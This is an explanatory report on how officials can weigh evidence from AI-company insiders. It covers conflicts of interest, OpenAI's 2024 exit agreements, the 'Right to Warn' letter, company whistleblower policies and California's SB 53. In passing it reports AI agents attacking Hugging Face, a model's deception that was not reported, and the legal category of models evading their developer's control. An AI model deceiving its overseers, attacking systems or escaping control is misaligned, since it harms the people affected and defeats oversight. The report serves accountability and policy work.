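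The signatories did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they also disagreed among themselves. Seventy signatories left comments, which are more informative than the letter. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. One of his colleagues did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. An anonymous signatory at Meta thought that people had exaggerated the models' advanced security capabilities. Another, at Anthropic,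 wrote that many politicians still suspected marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would escape human control in two years or four. Toner had described much the same gap to the Senate two years earlier.

The number of signatures is less informative than it looks. Nobody published how many employees had the chance to sign, so an official cannot tell whether the 533 people who signed at Anthropic were most of the relevant staff or a minority. The signatories included the chief scientists of several companies, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who have no special knowledge of how fast AI research is being automated.

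Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier," as Axios reported, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, by contrast, made demands of the signatories' own employers. "Pacing the Frontier" is closer to a position that staff and management share, so it is good evidence of what the industry will accept but weak evidence of dissent within it. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have doubted it was safe to put their names to even a letter their bosses had endorsed.

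### Advisers and government employees

Much expert advice reaches legislators in private. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). The briefing was to include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Of the three, only Cotra had recently seen evidence inside a company, and OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited what she could pass on.

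An expert on a regulator's staff, unlike a witness, can read every safety report as it arrives and notice what is missing. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became in 2024 the head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Toner urged Congress to streamline federal hiring so that more people with technical skills could make such moves.

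People also move from policy work into companies. Affiliation notes in the Carnegie study by Ziosi and her co-authors, published in November 2026, show that six of its 18 writers and advisers have changed employer since they began or finished their part. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI and Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services. Two others went to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Cuéllar co-led the 2025 California report that set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. That law governs Anthropic, and Chen's office receives incident reports under it.

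According to the notes, Cuéllar, Ball and Chen completed their work before they moved, and nothing in them suggests that anyone slanted the advice. But they don't include when each person began talking to the new employer. That date matters more than the start date, because someone who hopes for an offer has a reason to be agreeable. Ball is listed as an OpenAI employee among the July signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", so he had been at the company for at least three months when the study appeared. The same list has a Ben Buchanan, apparently the former White House adviser on AI, as a consultant to Anthropic.

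### How insider evidence goes wrong

A former employee's knowledge starts to go out of date on the day they leave. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified seven months later, by which time the company could have fixed its access controls. He also told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 model showed the first steps towards biological weapons risk. OpenAI had announced o1 only days before the hearing, so he was probably relying on what it had published. Kokotajlo told the New York council that OpenAI had taken days to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He may well be right, but he had left the company about two years before the attack.

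Even current staff see only part of a company. Coxon's work on pretraining gave him direct knowledge of how quickly models were improving, but much less knowledge of what the security and safety teams do with a model afterwards. A researcher who never meets the people responsible for a safeguard can easily conclude that it does not exist. Press coverage can also make a witness's experience look broader than it is. Fortune's headline on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had worked there for four months and spent the rest of that time at OpenAI.

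Shares in a former employer give a witness a reason to stay quiet or be kind about it, while a job with a competitor gives them a reason to be harsh. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which gives his criticism of the company some credibility. Zvi noted in *AI #195* in November that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Since none of his Anthropic shares had vested, that equity presumably came from OpenAI, which he also criticised. Margaret Mitchell testified to the Senate in 2024 about her years at Google while she worked at Hugging Face. She appeared in a personal capacity, which clarified whom she was speaking for but did not remove her interest as a competitor's employee.

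Officials also hear mostly from people who are worried, because satisfied employees have little reason to resign in public or write to a senator. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, and Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control. The council invited them largely because they had already raised the alarm, so their estimates are weak evidence of average opinion in the laboratories. Self-selection is a much smaller problem for factual claims, such as a report that a safeguard is missing, because an engineer's worry makes the report more likely but doesn't affect whether it is true.

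Secrecy makes all these problems harder to correct. An insider bound by a confidentiality agreement may be able to tell an official that something is seriously wrong but not show the evidence, and the company can deny the problem and say its own evidence is confidential. The dispute over whether OpenAI's researchers lost their jobs for sharing information about rogue agents is an example.

### Do insiders write their own industry's rules?

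Some critics think officials already listen to the industry too much. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer organised when he led the Senate. They write that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators and that the Senate published no comprehensive record of the discussions. Their argument extends to employees, because officials who cannot judge the technology themselves depend on people who can, most of whom have worked for a handful of companies and may still own shares in them. Even if everyone acts in good faith, officials may adopt the industry's view of which dangers matter and leave out the people whom poorly designed AI systems already harm.

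The spread of the idea of "pacing" is some evidence for this. On 4 September 2026, five weeks after the employees' letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to coordinate. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that initiatives "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. So the people who wrote the laws that govern OpenAI were using the language of a letter that OpenAI helped to draft. The shared phrase does not prove influence, because they may have reached the same view independently after the Hugging Face incident, which they treat as a warning in their letter.

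Companies also propose rules directly, and legislators can ask whom each proposal would burden. On 30 November Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, both of which Anthropic already has. He also wanted the government to be able to halt a model's development, and he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The first two measures would add little to Anthropic's burden and might weigh on a smaller rival. The other two would be a considerable burden on Anthropic, which had become a listed company only two weeks earlier.

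The reply to the critics is that excluding insiders would leave regulators uninformed without reducing the companies' influence. Executives and lobbyists would still meet with officials, but officials would lose the people best placed to contradict the companies. Toner warned the Senate that, without independent audits, lawmakers "are forced to rely on companies' own representations". The problem may be growing. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

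The reply is convincing on facts but weaker on policy. Nobody outside OpenAI could have told the Senate about its access controls, but plenty of people outside the industry can judge whether a licensing system or a waiting period is a good idea. Hickok and Rotenberg want public hearings, which would expose lobbying but would be useless to an employee with a confidential test result. An agency could still publish the names, employers and financial interests of the people it consulted while keeping what they told it secret.

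### Checking an insider's claim

Before relying on an account, an official can work through five points:

1. Establish when the person last had access, and which model or system the claim concerns.
2. Separate what the person saw from what colleagues told them.
3. Ask which documents would settle the matter, who wrote them and where the company keeps them. A title and a date are enough at this stage.
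4. Look for someone who learned the same thing separately, such as a member of another team, an outside evaluator or the victim of an incident. Two people who read the same internal message count as one source.
5. Record the person's shares, present employer and any dispute with the company. An interest is a reason to look for more corroboration, and a poor reason to ignore the claim.

Saunders's claim about access controls does well on most of these points. He had been one of the engineers who could have bypassed the controls, hundreds of others could have confirmed the claim, and a company normally keeps records of security flaws. The claim is weaker on date, since his knowledge ended in February 2024, and on interests, since he did not state in his written testimony whether he still held OpenAI shares. Toner's remark about fragile guardrails came from direct experience, but she gave no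 example that an official could use to look for documents or other witnesses.

The engineer in case C has no direct knowledge of the model's deception, because he heard about it from colleagues. But his information is recent, and he can say who told him and which monitoring system should have a record. The Office of Emergency Services can check the rest of his claim without his help, since it knows whether the company has filed a report.

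### How much a report should change an official's mind

A calculation with invented numbers helps show how much evidence a report or silence provides. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem with a model. If the problem exists, there is a 20% chance that an employee reports it. If it does not, there is a 1% chance that somebody reports one by mistake.

Of 1,000 such models, about 100 would have a hidden problem, and staff would report 20 of these. Staff would also wrongly report 9 of the 900 sound models. Of the 29 reports, 20, or 69%, would be correct. Of the 971 models with no report, 80, or 8.2%, would have a hidden problem. A report therefore raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 69%, while silence barely lowers it. Officials are mistaken to take comfort from an absence of complaints when most staff are afraid to complain.

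Now suppose that legal protection triples both rates, so that staff report 60% of real problems and 3% of imaginary ones. Officials receive 60 correct reports and 27 mistaken ones. A report is still right 69% of the time, because its value depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is still 20 to 1. The absence of a report has become more informative, however, since only 40 of the 913 models without one have a hidden problem, or 4.4%. Protection has also halved the number of problems that officials miss, from 80 to 40.

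The result is worse if protection also leads to more mistaken reports. If staff report 10% of sound models, officials receive 90 false alarms along with the 60 correct reports, so only 40% of reports are correct.

| Assumption | Reports if a problem exists | Reports if none exists | Chance of a problem after a report | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |
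| Strong protection | 60% | 3% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Strong protection, more false alarms | 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |

Even in the last case, officials find three times as many real problems as they did under weak protection, but they have to examine 150 reports instead of 29. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work an investigation takes and how much harm a missed problem could do. If a missed problem could kill thousands of people, 90 wasted inquiries would be worth it. But an office with only two or three people able to read a model evaluation might never reach the reports that matter.

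A second report from someone with separate knowledge can make up for much of the lost accuracy. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it raises the chance of a problem from 40% to 80%. With the original rates, it raises the chance from 69% to about 98%. A second person who only repeats what the first said adds no evidence, so the fourth check is very important.

Nobody knows the real rates for AI companies, and they probably vary with the kind of claim. Staff are less likely to be wrong about whether a company ran a test than about whether a model is dangerous. The rates also depend on the law. A statute that requires reasonable cause should produce fewer false alarms than one that requires only good faith, but it may also discourage employees who have seen only part of the evidence.

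## Finding what keeps employees from speaking

When a company's employees say nothing, an official needs to know what might have deterred them from speaking. Some deterrents are written into contracts, which anyone with a copy can check. Others come from an employee's immigration status, career or conscience, and these can keep people quiet even if the company never threatens them.

### How each pressure works

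A non-disclosure agreement typically treats everything the company has not published as confidential. It continues after the job ends, and the company can sue a person who breaks it. Some laws override these contracts for reports to the authorities, but they don't help an employee who has never heard of them. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". That belief may have been wrong, but it would still have kept the employee quiet.

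A researcher who tells an interviewer that her former employer is moving too fast may breach a non-disparagement agreement even though she reveals no secret. Some agreements also forbid signatories to mention that the agreement exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet former employee is satisfied or bound by a contract. When people asked William Saunders why he had left OpenAI, he answered "no comment", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024). Readers had to guess whether a contract was the reason. Some people later proposed that everyone in the field keep a web page stating that they had signed no secret agreement, and take it down if they ever signed one.

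Equity gives a company more leverage than a lawsuit does. Staff at a private AI company often receive much of their pay as shares or similar units, which "vest", or become theirs, in stages. They cannot sell these on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets holders sell to approved buyers. A company that controls both the shares and the sales can therefore punish a critic by cancelling the shares or by leaving the critic out of the next sale. A critic who is left out still owns the shares but may be unable to turn them into cash for years. A stock market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, should make exclusion from these sales less of a threat once staff are free to sell. It does not protect unvested shares, which an employee normally loses on dismissal.

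Some employees also risk losing the right to live in the country if they are dismissed. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, ties its holder to the employer that applied for it. A holder who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. An application for permanent residence may depend on the same employer. Courts rarely decide an employment dispute in 60 days, so a visa holder who wins the case may already have had to leave the country.

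The job market is also small for researchers who want to work on the most capable models, and the people hiring at one company have often worked at another. It is hard to measure how much this discourages employees from speaking, and experienced AI researchers are in such demand that a critic can probably find well-paid work somewhere. Safety researchers have fewer alternatives, because some of their work requires access to unreleased models. Wilson and colleagues quote another employee who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If a manager quietly gave someone duller projects, a court would have little evidence to examine.

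Finally, an insider may stay silent out of concern for the public. The safety employee in case A would have to describe how the model helped with a chemical weapon, and a malicious reader could use that description. An engineer who reports a security flaw before the company has fixed it may help a rival or a foreign intelligence service steal the model. People who take these dangers seriously are often the most worried about AI in general, so this concern may silence the staff whom officials most want to hear from. A confidential channel to people with secure systems would ease the concern, but money or a promise not to dismiss them would not.

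### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI received a "general release" to sign, a document that usually gives up legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's version also forbade them to criticise the company for life or even to acknowledge the agreement, according to the report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned. Non-disclosure agreements were common in the technology industry, but IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted that this penalty was unusual even there.

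OpenAI also told some employees to sign within seven days, though their original contracts allowed 60, and discouraged them from consulting a lawyer, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), which draws on documents Piper published. The company gave more time to those who insisted. When employees challenged the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned instead that they might not be able to take part in future tender offers.

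Daniel Kokotajlo left his governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity at stake at nearly $2 million and Gantt at about $1.7 million. It made up 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody outside knew about the terms because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. After refusing, Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI, but his non-disclosure agreement still covered what he had learned there.

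Vox published its first report on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day, saying that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, according to Gizmodo, leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing these terms. Their signatures do not prove that they had read the clause. But OpenAI said it had found the problem in February, and its chief operating officer signed an agreement with similar terms on 29 April.

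OpenAI withdrew most of the terms on 23 May. In a memo to former employees, described in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not the person had signed. Kokotajlo presumably kept his shares as a result. The company also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the clauses against recruiting its staff, and would remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers.

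The release made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they may also know the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Mowshowitz thought the memo might not bind OpenAI, since former employees had given nothing in return for the promise, and he pointed out that the memo did not mention tender offers. The company told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price regardless of where they worked, but that assurance would not cover someone excluded for what they had said.

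Not everyone thought OpenAI's conduct was far outside normal practice. A person who writes such agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that employees who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause. But this person considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual and about 21 days more typical, and objected to hiding a lifelong ban on criticism inside a release of legal claims.

In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements also restricted reports to government. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the payments Congress created for successful whistleblowers. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. If the allegations are accurate, the consent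 rule was worse for regulators than the ban on criticism, because it would have warned the company before any regulator learned of a problem.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, 13 insiders published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

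All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Thirteen signatories are too few to prove much, but current staff could lose their jobs as well as their equity, so we would expect this pattern if both mattered. That two former employees also stayed anonymous suggests that people still worried about something besides the job after leaving.

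The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
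4. It will not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it would sometimes protect a leak. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and would have to use a company's anonymous process first if it had an adequate one. A company could therefore have made public disclosures much rarer by adopting the second principle properly. But the signatories did not explain who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and employees and employers would often disagree about both.

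OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The company already had an anonymous hotline, as The Decoder noted, and had just formed a Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, was then a member of the committee, which made it a poor place to send complaints about him.

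Platformer also observed that the public accusations were thin. In the newspaper article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of specifics, or the signatories may have been mainly worried about the future. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, and that uncertainty is a drawback of broad secrecy.

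### What the companies have adopted since

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an organisation founded in Berlin that advises insiders, began campaigning in July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. By the end of that year only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a substantial policy, so outsiders can examine only those two in any detail.

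| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Dropped from standard exit papers in 2024; mutual clauses remain | Promised in 2024 for safety concerns |
| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line inside the company | Anonymous line inside the company, for breaches of its safety framework |
| 3. Open criticism, with secrets protected | Right to report to government agencies | Protection for outside reports, by its own account |
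| 4. No punishment for publishing as a last resort | No published commitment | No published commitment |

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and has since expanded it. The company's summary of the policy confirms employees' right to report to agencies including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general. In January 2026 AIWI welcomed two changes. The compliance team now coordinates reports, which reduces the role of the company's lawyers, whose job is to defend it. "AI safety concerns" are also now a separate category, with examples such as a breach of OpenAI's safety framework or gaps in red-teaming. Experts and senior leaders review these concerns, and a board committee may also review them, but AIWI could not tell whether the experts came from outside the company.

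Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. An outside firm's software takes anonymous reports and sends them to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credited Anthropic with promising to monitor how well the system works, and with publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The claim that regulators applied no pressure is doubtful, since SB 53, which includes rules on internal reporting, took effect two weeks later.

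Neither hotline meets the second principle, because both lead to people inside the company. Anonymity is also hard to keep. If only five people ran a test, a manager who reads a complaint about it can make a good guess at who wrote it.

AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published their policies only in fragments or not at all. But Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that the people who handle its whistleblower reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), three of eight developers, almost certainly the same three, earned top marks for protecting reports to government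 AI safety bodies. One of the three scored zero for protecting reports that the company had deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, the kind of report the tester in case B wants to make. The other five developers scored zero on both.

Even a good policy may not persuade staff to use an internal channel. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their companies, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so comparing them does not establish that internal reporting is dangerous. An employer also cannot easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator that it knows nothing about. The figures do show that a company learns from a hotline report that somebody has a complaint, so a hotline's value depends on how well it hides the person's identity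 and on what managers do next.

### What staff surveys can and cannot show

The published evidence on whether AI staff would raise a concern is weak. Wilson and colleagues quote from an anonymous survey by OAISIS/Third Opinion, a group that supports AI insiders and helped write the paper. They gave no sample size and promised a fuller analysis later. Gantt mentions a 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were worried about their employers' approach to AI, but also gives no sample size. Being worried is also different from being willing to report a concern. AIWI has developed a newer survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions, but AIWI uses the answers for its own strategy and for research on the field, and does not compare companies.

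None of these accounts can be used to estimate the percentage of staff who are afraid to speak, and collecting more answers would not help if staff chose whether to take part. Suppose 200 of 2,000 employees are afraid to speak. If a fifth of them answer the survey but only 2% of their colleagues do, there will be 40 answers from frightened staff and 36 from the rest. The survey would suggest that more than half of the staff are afraid, when the true share is 10%. A survey could also underestimate the share, because the most frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity. A survey organised by a group that helps whistleblowers probably attracts people who already have a concern, but nobody can calculate how much this skews the results.

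Individual answers are still useful. Even one can show that an employee wrongly believes reporting to the government breaks a contract, and a company could correct this misunderstanding with one email to all staff.

Actual disclosures are better evidence than survey answers. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. The true number is probably higher, since a journalist may reject a tip or disguise its origin. These insiders were willing to disclose something but not to be identified, and they chose the press, where legal protection is usually weakest. Another employee in the OAISIS/Third Opinion survey explained that choice by saying that publicity might be the most effective way to deal with an urgent problem. The employee would have preferred a more direct channel if one had existed.

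### What confidentiality protects

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many things secret. A trade secret is confidential business information that gives its owner an advantage, such as a training technique that took years to develop. If any employee could publish trade secrets by claiming to be worried about safety, companies would have less reason to invest in research and would probably share less with their own staff. The Information reported that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have used this argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections.

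Wilson and colleagues reply that a warning seldom needs to reveal a trade secret, because the finding that a model is dangerous often is not one, even if the method behind the safety test is. They add that whistleblowers who need to show secret evidence can give it to officials alone, and that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets. This last point is weaker than the other two, because strict contracts may be the reason there are so few examples.

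Model weights need even stricter protection. Someone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back. Rules that limit who may see the weights or discuss the systems guarding them protect the public as well as shareholders, but they can also hide carelessness. A rule against ever mentioning security, for example, would have kept Saunders from telling the Senate about OpenAI's access controls. A sensible rule would forbid publishing an unfixed flaw but allow employees to report it privately to the government.

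Companies also need staff to argue frankly. A researcher who writes "I think this model is unsafe to release" may be exaggerating to provoke discussion, and she may write more cautiously if she expects to be quoted in a newspaper. If she stops writing, a later investigator will find no record that anyone objected. Frequent leaks could therefore leave regulators with less evidence. But fear of management has the same effect, so a company that punishes dissent cannot convincingly justify its secrecy by saying it encourages debate.

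These arguments justify confidentiality agreements that allow reports to the authorities. They support non-disparagement agreements much less strongly, and none of them supports a clause that employees must keep secret.

### Reading a contract or policy

An employee should look beyond the exit letter to the employment contract, the equity plan and the company's policies, because a term in one can undo a promise in another. These are the points to check, ideally with an independent lawyer and before resigning:

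1. **What counts as confidential.** Look for a definition so broad that it includes the existence of a danger, and for an explicit exception for reports to the authorities.
2. **Who the exception covers.** "Law enforcement" may leave out safety regulators and legislators. A statement that the company does not "prohibit" a report is also weaker than a promise not to punish the person who makes it.
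3. **Notice or consent.** A duty to tell the company before contacting an agency, or to ask its permission, removes most of the value of a confidential report.
4. **Criticism.** Check how long the ban lasts, whether it covers true statements and public facts, and whether it is mutual, since OpenAI's 2024 release did not extend to mutual clauses.
5. **Secrecy about the agreement.** A person who cannot mention the contract may be unable to explain their silence to a colleague or a reporter.
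6. **Equity.** Find out whether the company can cancel vested shares, buy them back at a price it sets, or decide who may join a tender offer. Phrases such as "sole discretion" deserve particular attention.
7. **Rewards.** Some agreements ask the signatory to give up any payment from a government whistleblower programme.
8. **The deadline.** Compare the date in the exit letter with the period in the original contract, and ask in writing for time to consult a lawyer.
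9. **The promise against retaliation.** See whether it includes contractors and former staff, which concerns it covers, and who investigates a complaint about the most senior executives.
10. **Whether the promise binds.** A company can usually rewrite a policy on its own, but it needs the employee's agreement to change a signed contract.

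## Checking whether a disclosure is protected in California and other US states

After reading her contract, an employee still has to find out whether the law lets her disclose the information anyway. In California, two sections of the Labor Code matter most. Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Someone who isn't covered by one section may still be covered by the other. LawAI points out that both apply only to employees whose contracts come under California law, so a San Francisco company's staff in New York or London have to rely on other laws.

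### Section 1102.5: reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. She has to give the information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Her employer may not punish her for the report or adopt a policy that would prevent it. The law violated need not concern AI, so an engineer at an AI company can report securities fraud.

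The section does not restrict an employer's action against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, an exception that matters a good deal to companies whose most valuable assets are technical secrets. If an employee reports a crime and attaches the company's training code, the company can argue that it is punishing her for sharing the code and not for the report. Section 1107.1 has no such exception.

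More importantly, section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that break no law. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, a comment on an early version of the California report that led to SB 53, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out that a new law protecting AI staff only when they reported lawbreaking would probably be redundant, because section 1102.5 already did so. They recommended the wording of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Legislature adopted almost the same phrase but with a much higher threshold.

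### Section 1107.1: catastrophic dangers

The enacted text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this protection to covered employees, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code defines these incidents slightly more broadly than the rules on what companies must report to the state. Its definition includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads to a loss of property, whereas companies have to report such access only if it leads to death or injury.

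This difference could bring in many more people. LawAI reasons that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk that somebody steals the model weights, so a court could treat a substantial share of a laboratory's staff as covered. On a narrow reading, only members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk would qualify. The Legislature said the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours the broad reading. A company would reply that legislators deliberately restricted the group in the bill's last weeks. The definition also does not mention former employees, who have made many of the best-known disclosures about AI companies, so it is uncertain whether someone who has resigned still counts.

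A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on a model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must also exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident, in which the model must do one of the following:

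- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some large harms. If criminals direct a model to attack a hospital network, the attack has human oversight, so the risk does not count however many patients might die. LawAI adds that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times without meeting the single-incident test. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model contributed little to it. A fall in the company's share price does not count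 towards the $1 billion threshold.

SB 53 can protect a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in concluding that the law gives no protection until then. It treats the definition of a critical safety incident, most of which requires actual harm, as a list of what staff may report, but the statute uses that definition to determine who is covered and what the company must report. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, was broadly right when he told the newspaper that he thought protection applied "before or after" harm.

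Commentators also disagree about how sure an employee has to be. Tech Policy Press criticises SB 53 for demanding more than a good-faith belief, while LawAI regards "reasonable cause to believe" as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. LawAI is right that the phrase matches existing law, since section 1102.5 also uses it. But the standard is harder to meet under SB 53, because an employee may have to estimate how many people a danger could kill, which a worker reporting fraud does not have to do.

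The act protects disclosures to four recipients: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press has questioned whether "Attorney General" means the state or the federal one. It very likely means the state one, because the act also allows the attorney general to pass reports on to the federal government, which would make little sense if the office were federal. The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, so a covered employee who warns it about a catastrophic but lawful danger may lack the protection she would have had if she had warned the attorney general. If she reports a breach of the law, section 1102.5 covers a report to either office.

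A frontier developer also may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures, or enter into one that prevents her from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. An ordinary confidentiality agreement therefore cannot lawfully stop her from taking a qualifying report to the attorney general. It can still stop her from talking to a reporter, and the section does not prohibit a company from banning public criticism. The Public Press notes that the law does not mention the cancellation of shares. An employee could argue that cancelling her shares because of a protected report is retaliation, which SB 53 does not define.

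### How the transparency duties widen protection

SB 53's largest effect on insiders may come from its transparency duties, which hardly mention them. Because these duties are law, any employee can report a breach under section 1102.5, including a recruiter or a software engineer with no safety role. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees. LawAI considers the act's major success to be that staff can now report many more safety problems to the authorities.

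| Duty under SB 53 | Who must comply | What an employee might report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The company skipped a test that the framework promises |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Managers dropped a safeguard from the framework without explaining why |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments required only from large ones | A large developer's report leaves out the results of a risk assessment |
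| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The company assessed an internal model but sent no summary |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | A published claim contradicts the company's own tests |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The deadline has passed and the company has reported nothing |

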